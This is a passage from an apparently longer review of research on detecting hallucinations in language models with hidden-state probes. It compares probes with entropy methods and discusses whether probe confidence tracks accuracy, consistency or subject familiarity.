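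A linear probe seems to be enough. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of true and false statements and answers. Replacing the probe with a small neural network rarely raised the AUROC by more than 0.01.

The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* predict whether a question has high semantic entropy. For each training question, the model gives ten answers and a program labels their semantic entropy as high or low, so nobody needs to check whether the answers are right. The probes worked nearly as well on the hidden state just before the answer began, so a system could decline a question before writing anything.

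When training and test questions came from the same dataset, these probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On datasets not used in training, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. One explanation in the paper is that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model does well on in the training data, which doesn't carry over to other subjects.

The semantic entropy probes performed worse than the methods that sample ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they miss wrong answers that the model gives every time. The "long" answers in these tests were single sentences of about 100 characters, so the results don't show how well the probes work on biographies.

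### Finding false names and dates

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find false names, dates and citations in long text. They took the prompts in LongFact and added about ten times as many on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Five models wrote about 25,000 answers in total, including some to trivia questions. Claude labelled the details in the long answers, as before.

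A false detail may contain only one wrong token, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by scoring every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each detail. The researchers also trained a stronger "LoRA probe", which adds small trainable weights to the model itself. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
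|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, but on trivia, token entropy was slightly better than the linear probe. To measure semantic entropy on long answers, the researchers cut the text off just before each detail and sampled ten continuations. An earlier false claim could therefore make the continuations agree with each other.

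The trivia test included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. This removes borderline cases and probably inflates all the trivia results, so the drop in token scores from short to long answers in this study is partly due to the choice of questions.

LoRA probes can change what the model writes. Without a penalty for such changes, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. A penalty on changes to the output probabilities raised that rate to 53%, and the probe's AUROC on LongFact remained 0.89.

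On trivia, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. The loss was larger, about 0.10, when probes trained on trivia were tested on long answers. LoRA probes also worked on text by other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what they reached on their own model's text.

Even the LoRA probes miss many errors. If a user accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct details in LongFact answers, the LoRA probe for the smaller Llama catches 68% of the false ones, compared with 59% for the linear probe and 29% for token entropy. In an answer with 80 correct details and 20 false ones, the LoRA probe would flag about 14 of the false details and 8 of the correct ones, and miss about 6 errors.

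Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering when the probe's score became too high. On SimpleQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions the model attempted fell from 76% to 19%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 and right answers from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

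### Accuracy or consistency?

A probe trained to predict accuracy may learn something else that usually accompanies it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model together with a linear probe to predict, before the model answered, the probability it would assign to the correct option. They then tested it on categories of questions left out of the training.

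They compared the resulting confidence with accuracy, which is the probability of the right option, and with consistency:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer options) / log(number of options)

With four options, the two can differ sharply:

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
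| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

If confidence tracks how consistently the model answers, it is the same in the first two rows, even though the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other.

Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the probe's confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73. But on science and medicine, the confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model's predictions were far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option.

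On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the test questions, on easy multiplication, were very similar to training questions on easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, confidence followed consistency more and accuracy less as the questions became less similar to the training data.

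Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the concentration of their own answers, which works on any subject, and also learned how well they do on particular kinds of questions. The second came later in training and did not transfer to distant subjects. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy, so the probe wasn't just copying the answer probabilities from the model's output.

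A probe that tracks how consistently a model answers will therefore miss false claims that the model repeats every time, just as sampling does. A probe can still learn that the model is often wrong about a subject, but only with labelled examples from similar questions. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to long answers.

Kadavath and colleagues found a related problem in 2022 when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly transferred from trivia to maths and code but were poorly calibrated there. They noted that a predictor might learn only how hard questions are in general. As a partial check, they compared two similarly capable models trained on different text, and found that each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

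### Truth or familiarity?

Probes may also detect whether a model has learned much about a subject, rather than whether its claim is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of errors. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. But a model may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions him with the city. The same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

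To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association. For Llama-3-8B, the detection methods they tested had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors from associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others.

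These errors resemble correct answers partly because they are defined as errors that depend strongly on the subject's name. But altering the hidden states directly, instead of blocking attention, also affected these errors and correct answers in similar ways.

A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Errors from associations were 16% of Llama's errors. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUROC would still be 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90, or 0.85. The weakness matters more for well-known subjects, because errors from associations made up 14% of all answers about roughly the most popular third of subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular.

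A probe could also score well partly by recognising obscure details, even true ones, because Obeso and colleagues count details as false in both training and testing if Claude found too little information about them. Similarly, *Grounding Probes* (2026), which is about detecting text that a given source does not support, acknowledges that its test results can't show whether a probe responds to actual support or to the annotators' conventions.

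The strongest evidence that the probes detect more than obscure names is their AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 on MATH, a set of maths problems that have known answers and were not in the training data. But this result may partly reflect length. Each solution's score was the highest among its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher, and wrong solutions are often longer.
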